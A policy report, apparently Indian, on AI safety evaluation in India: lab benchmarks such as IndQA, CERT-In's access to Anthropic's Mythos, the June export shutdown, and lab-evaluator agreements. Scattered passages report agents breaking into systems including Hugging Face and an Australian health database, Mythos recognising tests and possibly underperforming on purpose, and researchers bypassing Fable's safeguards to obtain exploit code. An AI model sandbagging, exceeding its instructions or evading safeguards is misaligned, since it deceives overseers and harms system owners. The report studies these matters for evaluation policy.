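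The Collective Intelligence Project illustrates its case with a woman who tells a chatbot, in a mix of Hindi and English, that her husband sometimes hits her. She does not want him to go to jail, and asks what she can do to stay safe. The chatbot replies in English, cites section 4 of the 2005 domestic violence law, and tells her she can go to a protection officer or apply to a magistrate.

The Collective Intelligence Project considers this technically correct but insensitive, and gives two better answers in the woman's mix of languages. One, based on a counsellor's experience, offers her a confidential helpline. The other, drawing on legal organisations, explains that a court can order her husband not to harm her, which is different from sending him to jail.

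Both are clearly better for her, but an ordinary safety benchmark would miss the difference because the original answer contains nothing harmful. The "correct" answer is only half right on the law, however, because section 4 covers reports to a protection officer, while applications to a magistrate come under section 12. The improved legal answer leaves out that a husband who breaks a protection order can go to prison for up to a year, which this woman would particularly want to know. Local knowledge improved the tone and the choice of advice, but a lawyer would still need to check the test's model answers line by line.

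### Anthropic's evaluations in farming and law

Anthropic (2026) announced when it opened its Bengaluru office on 16 February 2026 that it was working with Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project on evaluations of "locally relevant tasks" in fields such as agriculture and law. The experts come from Indian nonprofits, including Digital Green, which works with farmers, and Adalat AI, which works on access to the courts. Karya describes the method only briefly, as using community and expert input. If the method follows Samiksha, Karya's workers write most of the questions, and the nonprofits suggest topics and check the judgements.

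The evaluations are behind schedule. In January the Collective Intelligence Project expected to launch benchmarks with Anthropic at the February summit, but Anthropic was still building them then and gave no results, number of questions or release date. Anthropic said it intended to publish the evaluations for others to use, but it is unclear whether it has since done so. Publishing the questions would let the IndiaAI Safety Institute run them on any lab's model. Anthropic did not promise to publish its own models' scores.

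On the day of the announcement, Adalat AI also launched a national WhatsApp helpline with Anthropic's support. The helpline uses Claude, Anthropic's model, to give people updates on their court cases and to translate and summarise legal documents. Adalat AI sees real questions from litigants every day through this service, so it can write an unusually good test. But it depends on Anthropic for the helpline, and if the test showed that Claude often misstated bail conditions in Marathi, Adalat AI would have to publish bad news about its own service and its sponsor. The Collective Intelligence Project could reduce this conflict of interest by having lawyers with no connection to the helpline check the test questions.

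Anthropic describes the evaluations as tests of performance that will help it improve its models for Indian users and businesses. Their subjects still bear on safety, since a wrong pesticide dose can poison a farm worker and a wrong court date can make someone lose a case. The announcement does not cover harmful requests, manipulation or agents that exceed their instructions.

### Amodei's offer

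Three days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further, telling the summit that Anthropic hoped to work with India on testing and evaluating models for safety and security, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic seeks deeper AI cooperation with India*. He also wanted to share more information with the Indian authorities. He was concerned about autonomous behaviour in advanced systems and about misuse by individuals or governments, and he pointed to the work of national safety institutes as a foundation.

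This offer is much closer to what Ravindran and Joshi have asked for than the work with Karya is, because it concerns the risks that led to the agent incidents later in the year. But it is also much less definite, since Amodei named no Indian body, model or date, at least in the published accounts of the speech.

It is unclear whether a formal agreement followed. One obstacle was that a lab cannot easily sign an agreement with India's safety institute, which still lacks a legal form. MeitY or CERT-In could sign instead. Some Indian agencies have had early access to a restricted Anthropic model since June for cybersecurity work, according to Lakshmi T (2026), in *Explained*, but using a model to find flaws in an agency's own software does not test the model itself.

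### OpenAI's IndQA

In November 2025, OpenAI released IndQA, a set of 2,278 questions in 12 languages, including English and Hinglish (the everyday mix of Hindi and English). The questions cover ten areas, such as food, history, religion, literature, sport, and law and ethics. OpenAI worked with 261 Indian experts, who wrote the questions directly in each language instead of translating them.

The experts also wrote a marking scheme for each question. For a question about why a particular dish is cooked at a Tamil harvest festival, the scheme might give five points for the link to the new rice crop, three for the custom of letting the pot boil over and two for the right regional name. An answer with only the first and last would score seven out of ten. A second AI model marks the answers.

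To remove easy questions, OpenAI then tested the candidate questions on its best models of the time and kept those that most of the models answered badly. GPT-5, its leading model that November, scored about 35 per cent on the remaining questions, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored less than a point lower. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5, so a lender can't judge today's chatbots by these figures.

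The filtering also makes the scores understate the models' general knowledge of India. If experts wrote 5,000 questions and the older models could answer 3,000 of them, the benchmark would keep the other 2,000. A new model that got 700 of these right would score 35 per cent, but if it could also answer the 3,000 easier ones, it would have answered 74 per cent of the original questions correctly. OpenAI acknowledged that choosing questions its own models had failed could disadvantage those models against competitors'. It also warned against comparing scores across languages, because each language has different questions.

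The benchmark has fairly few questions for some combinations of language and area. An even spread of its 2,278 questions over 12 languages and ten areas would give about 19 for each combination. If each answer were marked pass or fail, a score of 35 per cent on 19 Odia questions about law would have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points.

IndQA tests cultural knowledge, so it cannot reward a model for refusing a dangerous request. It can also miss harm in an otherwise good answer. For a question about a traditional remedy, the scoring scheme might award points for the name of the plant, the region and the customary use. A model that gave all three and then recommended a poisonous dose would get full marks unless the expert had included a deduction for that. OpenAI could fairly cheaply turn part of IndQA into a safety test by asking the same experts to add such deductions, starting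 with the questions on law and food.

### Microsoft and Google

Of the four labs' Indian projects, Microsoft's deal most directly with safety. Smith and Crampton write that Microsoft is helping to lead MLCommons' effort to extend its AILuminate safety benchmark to Asian languages.

Microsoft has a conflict of interest because it sells AI services and helps design a test for them. Working in a consortium with competitors, universities and public bodies limits this conflict, since the other members would object if the prompts favoured Microsoft's products. They would be less likely to object if the test left out a weakness that all the companies' models share.

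Microsoft Research has also run the largest evaluations of Indian-language answers. According to Microsoft, Pariksha, an earlier project with Karya, collected 90,000 judgements from people and 30,000 from AI models, covering 29 models in 10 languages. If the human judgements were spread evenly, each model received about 310 in each language, whereas most scores in MeitY's pilot were based on five answers. Karya's *Evaluating Multilingual LLMs at Scale* describes a job for Microsoft Research, apparently the same one, that took three weeks. By comparison, the IndiaAI Mission took 10 months to choose five research projects. A ministry that wanted to test a new model quickly in 10 languages could hire Karya, as Microsoft did.

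Google has worked more on language data and skills than on safety tests. Project Vaani, which the Indian Institute of Science leads with Google's funding, collected speech in Indian dialects, and Karya recruited nearly 48,000 people for its part of the project. Karya also supported Project Euphonia, Google's effort to make speech recognition work for people with unusual speech. Both projects could prevent harm, for instance by making a voice assistant less likely to mishear an amount of money. In 2024, Google's researchers released IndicGenBench, which covers 29 Indian languages. Like IndQA, it is a skill benchmark, and it tests tasks such as translating and summarising. It is unclear what, if anything, Karya evaluated for Google DeepMind.

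### Are the labs just improving their products?

The labs give public-spirited reasons for this work. Anthropic says its models still perform better in English than in Indian languages, and that it wants more people to benefit from them. Smith and Crampton warn that people in richer countries use AI about twice as much as people in poorer ones, and compare the gap to unequal access to electricity. Amodei describes India, the largest democracy, as a natural partner in managing the risks.

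The commercial reasons are also clear. India is the second-largest market for Claude.ai, and Anthropic's annualised revenue there doubled between October 2025 and February 2026. By August the company had hired a managing director, a head of policy and a head of applied AI for India, Lakshmi T reports. Microsoft committed $17.5 billion to India in 2025, according to Nolan. Labs also have a political reason to make voluntary arrangements work, since the government is considering a legal framework for them.

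A sceptic can therefore argue that the local work is mostly product development, though the labs call it safety. On this view, the labs pay Indians to find out where a product disappoints Indian customers, then fix it and sell more of it in India.

Of the projects described here, only the MLCommons benchmark was designed from the start to measure unsafe answers. Anthropic's announcement lists its work with Karya under a heading about language capabilities, next to the collection of better training data in ten Indian languages. IndQA tests knowledge, and the New Delhi commitments are about effectiveness.

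Nearly half of Claude's use in India is for programming and mathematics, so farming and law are odd subjects for Anthropic to test if it wants only to please its present customers. It may be thinking of future customers, since agriculture employs nearly half of India's workers and Anthropic is already working towards farming services that use Claude. The evidence also fits a simple wish to do some good.

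The labs' motive matters less than its effect on what they test. Commercial interest gives labs a reason to fix failures that annoy customers once they notice them, such as the flat-rate loan error, and a lab with a large Indian business will probably find more of these than a ministry with 4 crore rupees a year. That reason is weaker when the harm falls on someone other than the customer. A lender may be happy with a chatbot that steers borrowers to the more expensive loan, and a fraudster may be happy with one that writes convincing messages in Bhojpuri. No customer will complain about an agent that quietly breaks into another company's server. Public money should go first to tests for these cases, because labs have the least commercial reason to run them.

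The interests also differ over publication. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) welcome the New Delhi commitments but fear that these could become a box-checking exercise. They want companies to regularly publish detailed results of their own tests and to tell the communities that helped what has changed as a result. They also want evaluations that are independent of the labs. Some labs offer researchers access, but the labs choose the researchers, and outsiders who test a model without permission may face legal threats. Bhatia and colleagues propose a promise not to penalise good-faith research, similar to the protection many software companies already give people who report security flaws.

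Karya has the languages, workers and experience to be one of India's most useful testers, but its partners include the government and all four foreign labs in this section, so it has good reason not to embarrass any of them. Its workers may also write training examples for a lab one month and test questions the next. The model would then do better on the test than on real users' questions, because it has learned from the same people's way of writing. Karya could keep separate groups of workers for the two jobs, and insist on a clause in every evaluation contract that lets it publish the results after, say, six months. A lab that refused would probably be treating the work as product research, and Karya could fairly say so.

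## Access to restricted foreign models

Karya's workers can question any model on general sale, but in 2026 that excluded the models best at breaking into computers. Anthropic offers its Mythos models only to organisations it has approved, because a model that can find a flaw for a program's owner can also find it for an attacker. On 3 November, IT ministry sources said that CERT-In now had access to Mythos, according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026).

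CERT-In plans to use the model to look for flaws in software. With this user access, the agency would learn about the software, but it would need evaluator access to learn about the model itself.

### One model, two kinds of access

Suppose CERT-In copies a government website's login system and uses Mythos to search it for flaws. The model reports 100, and the agency's engineers confirm 40, which they can then repair. To estimate how much the model misses, they could plant 50 flaws in the copy beforehand and count how many it finds. CERT-In may well run a small evaluation like this, because it intends to begin by studying the model's abilities and risks. But the count would only show how useful Mythos is as a search tool, not whether it would run the same search for a criminal or try out a password it found in the code.

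| Question | With user access | With evaluator access |
|---|---|---|
| Does this login system have flaws? | Yes, this is the normal use | Yes, but this is not the purpose |
| How well can the model attack systems? | Partly, for the version on offer | Yes, including unreleased versions |
| Do the safeguards stop a criminal? | Only by trying to get round them, which the terms may forbid | Yes, by testing with the safeguards on and off |
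| Does the model behave differently when it suspects a test? | Hardly, from finished answers | Better, if the lab shares full records of the model's reasoning |
| How often does it exceed its instructions? | Only in the user's own runs | Also in the lab's logs |
| Is the next version more dangerous? | Only after release | Before release |

An organisation with user access to two versions of a model could partly test how well its safeguards work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, with strong safeguards in Fable and fewer in Mythos. CERT-In could send 200 requests for attack code to each. If Mythos fulfilled 180 and Fable fulfilled 9, Fable's extra safeguards would have stopped 95 per cent of the requests that Mythos fulfilled. But a user who sends 200 such requests looks like an attacker, so CERT-In would need Anthropic's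 permission for the test as well as access to the models.

In the same announcement, Anthropic promised the US government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that officials could run their own tests before a broad release. It also promised staff to work alongside the evaluators, computing power for their tests, and prompt notice of serious ways to bypass the safeguards. India has no published arrangement of this kind.

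Britain's AI Security Institute has had at least some access to restricted foreign models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. It also published an evaluation of Mythos Preview, the first Mythos model, six days after Anthropic announced it. The model solved 73 per cent of expert-level hacking puzzles of a kind no model could complete before April 2025, according to Takshashila Institution's *Three Things India Should Do in the Age of Accelerated Vulnerability Discovery*.

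Evaluators also need help from the lab to study rare behaviour. Break-ins occurred in about one in 47,000 of Anthropic's evaluation runs. At that rate, an outside evaluator would need about 141,000 similar runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. Mythos Preview's listed price is 25 dollars per million input tokens (fragments of words) and 125 dollars per million output tokens. If each run used 100,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens, it would cost 5 dollars. The whole test would cost about 700,000 dollars, more than the IndiaAI Mission's safety strand gets in an average year. An evaluator with access to the lab's logs could read the existing records instead.

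Even a long series of tests can miss some behaviour. *The Making of a Mythos*, a brief from the Indian defence think tank MP-IDSA, cites reports that Mythos showed signs of recognising a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts, often without mentioning it, and may have deliberately underperformed. CERT-In could receive a list of flaws from such a model without realising that the model had left some out.

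### From Project Glasswing to the June shutdown

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to let defenders use Mythos Preview before attackers had anything similar. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, received user access, along with more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes their task as finding and fixing weaknesses in their own important systems, and Anthropic offered up to 100 million dollars' worth of free use.

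Takshashila Institution, a policy research centre in Bengaluru, described the original group with access as entirely American. Nationality was not the only barrier, since Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April that some American agencies had access but CISA, the main US civilian cyber defence agency, did not.

India began asking for access to Mythos within weeks. By 29 April the government was in talks with Washington and Anthropic (Kumar, 2026, *India In Talks With US, Anthropic To Get Mythos' Early Access*). Nasscom asked Anthropic to give Indian firms access. ThePrint reported in late May that CERT-In was testing Aadhaar and the government's login systems, while Infosys checked its Finacle banking software. The companies had no access to Mythos, so they used a version of Claude Opus, a generally available Anthropic model.

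On 2 June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Fewer than ten were Indian, some public and some private, and their names remained secret, according to Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026). MyInd's *India secures early access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI for critical sectors* reports that the government had asked for CERT-In to be included. It is unclear whether Anthropic agreed at that stage, but the ministry's later statements suggest that it did not. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) lists safety testers among its priorities for later rounds, which might eventually benefit India's safety institute.

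A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners. On 12 June, it received a US export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everybody. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Anthropic said its other models would stay available, so the Indian bodies with Mythos Preview presumably kept access to it.

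The cause was a dispute about safety testing. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic replied that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It then trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

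US government evaluators ran their own tests of the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. India had lost access to the model because of an evaluation it took no part in, and its officials could not check whether the danger had justified the order or whether the fix worked.

### The assurances and the 60 to 70 per cent

On 25 June, MeitY's S. Krishnan raised the shutdown while in Washington for the summit of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to build AI supply chains without China. He told Seth (2026), in *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*, that American officials had given what he took to be an assurance that "access to technology, once it is provided, will not be cut off". Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary for economic affairs, was vaguer in public, speaking of a "gradual, measured approach" to releasing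 Anthropic's models, according to Open Magazine's *US, India Working on Structured Framework for Safe Rollout* (2026).

The next day, the US Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported. These were American organisations. Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July. Gupta (2026) reported in *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* that Washington had kept its restrictions on Mythos 5, but Anthropic said the government had lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic also said it was still working with the government on access for international partners, so by either account Indian agencies still had to wait for Mythos 5.

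Krishnan said on 3 July that India would not wait, and gave an estimate that reporters understood in two ways. Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026) reports that existing models could carry out 60 to 70 per cent of the security testing, but Gupta quotes Krishnan as saying that the models in use were "around 60-70% as capable as Mythos". A report of his remarks ten days later, *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026), also refers to capability, so he probably meant the models' capability.

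The difference between the two versions matters because a model 65 per cent as capable as Mythos might find nearly all the simple flaws in a system and almost none of the difficult ones. Mythos is unusually good at linking separate weaknesses into one attack. If a login system has 65 simple flaws and 35 that matter only in combination, the substitute model could complete every planned test and still miss all 35, which an attacker with a better model could exploit.

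None of these reports explains how the ministry arrived at the figure, and outside comparisons vary widely. MP-IDSA notes that Mythos found 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, while Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 in a similar study, about 8 per cent as many. It also cites British tests in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos. The ministry's estimate could therefore be fair for some models and tasks but far off for others. CERT-In could now check it by running Mythos on systems that the other models have already searched.

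### CERT-In's cautious start

By July, CERT-In had set up a sandbox, or "war room", where it used other models to find and fix flaws in government code. Krishnan called the exercise a dry run for Mythos. In October, Anthropic replaced its Glasswing arrangements with a three-tier access programme that includes Mythos 5.1. It is unclear which tier or version CERT-In received.

The ministry sources who disclosed the access in November said CERT-In would "slowly route" material to the model, to avoid creating a worse problem than the one it was trying to solve. This is sensible, since a complete list of flaws in Aadhaar would be extremely valuable to a thief. According to MP-IDSA, unauthorised users had also gained access to Mythos Preview through an outside vendor on the day Anthropic announced Glasswing.

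The summary introducing the Free Press Journal article also mentions limited datasets and an isolated environment, but the article itself, from the news agency PTI, includes neither detail. Isolation is plausible because CERT-In built the July sandbox partly to prepare for Mythos, but no independent source confirms that the agency uses Mythos there.

An "isolated" sandbox could also be less isolated than it sounds. Glasswing participants accessed Mythos Preview through Anthropic's own service or a large American cloud company. If CERT-In does the same, a sandbox can keep the model away from the live Aadhaar database, but CERT-In would still have to send the code under test to the servers that run the model.

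### Does dependence make Indian testing fragile?

CERT-In now has what India spent months requesting, and could lose it as quickly as Anthropic's customers lost Fable. The argument that this makes Indian testing fragile has four premises:

1. The models best at finding flaws belong to foreign companies, which control the servers.
2. A company or its government can withdraw a model at any moment, for reasons that India cannot examine.
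3. Testing has to continue, because software and models keep changing.
4. India has no substitute that can do the same tests.

If all of these are true, an Indian testing programme can stop overnight because of a decision in Washington.

Foreign control of access to these models is hard to dispute. Using several American labs would protect India against a quarrel with one company, but they all answer to the US government. That government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Hosting the models in India would not solve the problem either. Lakshmi T reports that Anthropic now serves Indian customers from Amazon's data centres in India, but the June directive applied to foreign nationals wherever they were.

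The June events also showed how suddenly a model can become unavailable. Anthropic said the directive gave no specific details of the security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence. But Anthropic kept its other models running and restored Fable within three weeks. A tester who had written scripts for Fable could have switched to an older Claude model, with some loss of quality.

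The premise that testing must be continuous is weaker than it looks, at least for software, because a repair remains in place after the model that found the flaw is no longer available. Suppose Mythos finds 500 genuine flaws in one week and the responsible department can repair 20 a week. That is 25 weeks of work, so a three-week shutdown of the model would not delay any repairs. Anthropic itself says that checking and patching flaws, rather than finding them, now holds defenders back. MP-IDSA makes a similar point about India, where the WannaCry attack hit machines that still lacked a patch Microsoft had released two months earlier.

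CERT-In's advisory of 26 April told organisations to assume that attackers could exploit a newly disclosed critical flaw within hours. If the agency lost access to Mythos on the day of such a disclosure, it could not wait three weeks to find out which government systems had the flaw.

India's dependence on foreign labs for access is a bigger problem for evaluating their models than for using them. An agency that wants to search a login system for security flaws can use another model instead of Mythos, though perhaps less effectively. But an agency that wants to know whether Mythos itself is safe has to test Mythos.

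### Models that India can run itself

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can download the model and run it on local machines. Gupta names two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Qwen, that Indian companies were considering after the shutdown. No foreign government can switch off a copy that already runs in India, and the code under test can stay on site.

CERT-In could use an open model to search government software for common flaws, check old systems every night and practise its response to an AI-assisted attack. It could also fine-tune the model on Indian banking software. Testers can remove an open model's safeguards, record every step and repeat a run exactly, so for that model India would have much of what evaluator access provides.

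The evidence that open models can find serious flaws is encouraging but limited. In Anthropic's tests, the open-weight Kimi K2.7 identified the same flaws as Fable had in the Amazon report and reproduced the demonstration attack. But Anthropic had a strong interest in showing that others could do this, and it said the case involved none of the special abilities of a Mythos model. The tests do not show that Kimi would find a long chain of flaws that human reviewers had missed for years.

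India also could not learn from testing Kimi whether Mythos exceeds its instructions. Criminals can remove an open model's safeguards as easily as testers can. Jaspreet Bindra, co-founder of the firm AI&Beyond, warned Gupta that Washington might see widespread use of Chinese models as a geopolitical signal, which could make it harder to negotiate access to American ones.

Testers can do more with Indian models than with foreign ones. The government can make access a condition of funding, so the safety institute could examine Sarvam AI's or BharatGen's training data, test early versions, and delay a release until the developer has fixed a fault. No foreign lab has promised India anything close to this. Testers could also measure how Hindi or Odia training data changes a model's safeguards, if a developer were willing to train several versions.

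India could not yet count on an Indian model to find the hardest flaws, since Agarwal and Jain found no published scores for Indian models on cybersecurity benchmarks. MP-IDSA still favours Indian models because they would help India build its own security tools, with foreign open models as a stopgap. Its account of MayaOS, an operating system meant to replace Windows, suggests a need for patience. The Defence Ministry has been developing MayaOS since 2021 but has installed it on only a few of its systems.

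A mix of open and Indian models would probably be good enough to keep CERT-In's routine searches of software going through another shutdown. The agency would have to use them regularly, though, because staff who have worked only with Mythos for a year would need time to adapt their methods to a weaker model.

### What a guarantee would have to say

Of these options, only a negotiated guarantee could let India test the closed models themselves. The assurance Krishnan described does not go that far. It was verbal, and the public account comes from the Indian side. It covers technology "once it is provided", so it does not cover models India has not yet received. It also cannot stop a company from withdrawing access for its own reasons. MP-IDSA gives the example of Goldman Sachs, which cut off Claude in Hong Kong in April after a strict reading of its contract.

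Nikhil Narendran, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, told Gupta that India should ask for the same treatment as US allies, or at least for a transparent framework for trusted partners. With written criteria, CERT-In would know what it had to do to keep its access. A notice period would help even more, because with 30 days' warning the agency could finish urgent searches and move the rest to another model. The US government would presumably insist on an exception for emergencies, and the June directive shows how broadly it might use one.

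Even a reliable guarantee of this kind would secure only user access. CERT-In could use the best available model to search software for vulnerabilities without ever testing the model's safeguards. To provide for such testing, the text would have to name an Indian evaluator and give it early access to new models, permission to attack their safeguards, and enough computing power to do so. Anthropic's promises to the US government would be a good starting point for the wording.

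The European Union is relying on law instead. A spokesperson said the EU would secure access to models "if needed" once its AI Office gained enforcement powers in August 2026, according to Entrepreneur India's *Mythos is Coming to India*. India has no comparable power, but it has some leverage. The Takshashila Institution points to more than 2,100 offices that multinational companies run in India for engineering and other work, many of them owned by Glasswing members. These offices depend on Indian electricity and networks, which gives their owners a reason to want CERT-In to have good tools.

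That is a strong argument for user access, but it gives a lab little reason to let Indians examine an unreleased model. To get that access, India would do better to offer tests that the lab's present evaluators may not be able to do well. Anthropic's figure of over 99 per cent for its new filter is not broken down by language. An Indian team could translate the blocked requests into Hindi, Tamil and Bengali, rewrite some in Roman letters, and check whether the filter still blocks them.

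## How to judge a collaboration between a lab and a public body

If Anthropic let an Indian team test its filter in Hindi, both sides would probably call the work an independent evaluation. Yet the team might be using prompts that Anthropic had picked, and might need Anthropic's permission to publish. "Independent" covers several conditions, and it is easier to check them one at a time:

1. Who chooses the tests?
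2. Who pays?
3. What access does the tester get?
4. Who decides what to publish?
5. Can the results change a release?

### What evaluators have negotiated

Labs have begun to take in embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside the company. The nonprofit Transluce has published unusually full terms for one such arrangement. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, starting in early December 2026, of OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce can also run some tests of its own, and it may ask for more access during the review, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers can judge how much the refusals mattered.

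Transluce takes no fee, though OpenAI pays for its computing. METR, another nonprofit evaluator, is funded by donations but has received access and free model use from several labs. Anthropic is paying its first embedded evaluator, Accenture's AI arm Faculty, according to coverage linked in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026).

Evaluators' access to models varies just as much. Transluce will see a few models, at least one of them internal, along with their raw reasoning, but does not consider this comparable to an employee's access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had started to get "employee-like access". According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), draft EU rules would let the European Commission require a model's parameters and every level of access the provider's own staff have.

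Labs and evaluators have disagreed most over publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators publish, although both had recently promised them editorial freedom. The labs feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Stan reports that Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to approve reports by new firms while those firms learn how its models work. India's institute would be a newcomer, so it should settle who decides what it can publish before it tests anything.

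A lab has good reason to withhold some details, such as a working method for getting round its safeguards. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) describes a reasonable compromise in which Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing text. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats as essential a similar right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of Apollo's work at OpenAI.

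Transluce also has that right, but it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This gap is serious because the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

Test results can change a release only if they arrive in time and someone is required to act on them. In a review published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review came out 16 weeks after that July date, so unless METR raised the point privately much sooner, its finding could influence only later decisions.

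### Independence is not competence

An independent evaluator may lack the expertise to spot a problem. A professor of Hindi literature with no ties to the lab or the lender, for example, may not notice that the chatbot picked the more expensive loan. The lender's own credit officer would notice at once, but might not tell the public.

In a hypothetical case, a model has 100 serious faults. The lab's own team finds 80 and discloses 20 of them, while an independent but inexperienced institute finds 20 and publishes them all. The public learns of 20 faults either way. The lab's team may still protect users better, because the lab can fix all 80 if it wants to. But outsiders cannot tell whether it has fixed the 60 it did not disclose.

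Anthropic lists expertise and independence as separate requirements for evaluators, who should understand how tests of frontier models go wrong and should not hold shares in the company. The list is sensible, though Anthropic is one of the companies under evaluation. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the labs' industry body, also distinguishes between adding independent methods and supplementing a lab's expertise.

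Even a skilled evaluator can't reliably measure some risks. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might undermine human control. For instance, it is hard to tell whether training has aligned a model or only taught it to do well on alignment benchmarks. An Indian institute that joined this work would help invent the tests. Refusals in Hindi are much easier to measure, and a new institute could build its reputation on measuring them.

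Competence also depends on explaining how an evaluation was done. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends publishing enough for readers to judge an evaluation's quality and limits and, where feasible, for other evaluators to repeat it. MeitY did this with its pilot benchmark, so outsiders can find its faults.

### Australia's memorandum

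Anthropic and the Australian government signed a memorandum of understanding in Canberra on 1 April 2026. Anthropic (2026) said it would share findings on emerging abilities and risks with Australia's AI Safety Institute and take part in joint safety and security evaluations.

The signed text, which the Australian Government (2026) published in full, is more limited. It provides for "technical exchanges and collaborations" with the institute and similar bodies, to promote a shared understanding of AI's abilities and risks. It does not include joint evaluations, early access or a timetable. The joint evaluations are therefore a voluntary commitment from Anthropic's own announcement. Ayres, the minister who signed for Australia, kept closer to the text in his statement, saying that Anthropic intended to work with the institute to understand AI's most advanced abilities.

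Australia cannot enforce the memorandum, which is a statement of intent without legal effect and commits neither side to future arrangements. A briefing that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released under freedom of information law compares the memorandum to a "head agreement", under which departments might negotiate detailed arrangements on subjects such as AI safety. In March, officials were also discussing a confidentiality deed with Anthropic. If the two sides have agreed on more precise terms for access or publication, those terms may be in a document that remains secret.

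Anthropic gave four research institutions Claude credits worth 3 million Australian dollars, mainly for medical research and computing education. The briefing records no government grants involving Anthropic.

However, Australia also wants Anthropic to invest in the country, which the briefing puts first among the ministers' aims, ahead of managing AI's effects on society. A government that hopes for data centres may hesitate to publish a bad result about the investor's model. The memorandum partly guards against this by ruling out preferential treatment in procurement, grants and regulatory decisions.

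An agreement with one lab does not cover other labs. *Anthropic signs MOU with Singapore on AI safety* (Koh, 2026) reports that in June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian health-care database, and that the prime minister did not disclose it until September.

### Singapore's memorandum

Singapore's digital ministry signed its own memorandum with Anthropic on 14 October 2026. It provides for technical exchanges on model evaluation, testing standards and incident response (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU*). Anthropic also offered data on how people use Claude and help with skills. The two sides announced no sum of money, and it is unclear whether the memorandum has legal force.

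Incident response would be especially useful to India, where CERT-In had to rely on voluntary disclosures to learn that agents had entered Indian systems. But Koh reports that at the launch Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for the region, promised only that the company would share information on cyber incidents as quickly as it responsibly could. That leaves Anthropic to decide what is responsible. A deadline such as "within 72 hours of confirming that an agent entered a system in the country" would let officials check whether the company had kept its promise. Sellitto also said that Singapore gets no priority access to unreleased models.

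Singapore also has a financial stake in Anthropic, because its sovereign wealth fund, GIC, led the company's $30 billion fundraising round in February 2026. Anthropic's own rule is that an evaluator should not hold shares in the company it evaluates. GIC and the ministry's testers are separate bodies, and there is no sign that one influences the other, but a finding that delayed a major model could cost the state money. The ministry could deal with this by declaring the holding in every evaluation it publishes. India has a similar problem at home, because the IndiaAI Mission funds the models that its safety institute should test.

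Neither government's announcement included test results. It is unclear whether Australia's institute has since completed a joint evaluation with Anthropic. Singapore's agreement was less than eight weeks old in early December, so it was too soon to expect one.

### The criteria applied

In the table, "undisclosed" marks a term that the published agreements, statements and press accounts leave open. The parties may have settled it privately.

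| Arrangement | Who chooses the tests? | Who pays? | Tester's access | Who may publish? | Can results change a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Australia | Undisclosed | Undisclosed for tests | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | No such term in the signed text |
| Anthropic and Singapore | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | No priority access to unreleased models; otherwise undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
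| CERT-In's use of Mythos | CERT-In, presumably, for the software it searches | Undisclosed | User access | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| New Delhi commitments | Each company | Each company, presumably | None promised to outsiders | Each company | No such term in the published summaries |
| Anthropic's evaluations with Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project | Indian experts and workers; Anthropic's say undisclosed | Anthropic, probably | Undisclosed | Anthropic intends to publish the test items; terms for scores undisclosed | Undisclosed |
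| Samiksha | Civil society groups, workers and researchers | Undisclosed | Models' answers | The partners, who have published a paper and a leaderboard | Undisclosed |
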